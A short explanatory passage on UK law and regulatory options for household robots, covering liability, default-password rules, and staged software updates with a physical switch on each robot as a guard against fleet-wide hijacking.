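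In the United Kingdom, employers have a general duty to protect workers and visitors from their machines, including robots. Since 2024, the law has also provided for a company, rather than the passenger, to be responsible for how a self-driving car drives. It has no equivalent provision for household robots. British law does ban easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer products, which would stop the simplest hijackings but not those that exploit a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service.

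Stricter approval of individual robots would not fully address the risks from fleets. An inspector could test one robot thoroughly and pass it, but the manufacturer could then sell 100,000 copies and send them all a new AI model overnight. Ingold suggests borrowing a method from American medical regulators, who can approve in advance the kinds of changes a company may make to its software. For robots, regulators could also require companies to send each update to a small number of machines first and wait before sending it to the rest. That would catch many accidental flaws while they affected only dozens of homes. It would do little against an attacker who had taken over the update channel, so the switch on the robot itself would still matter.
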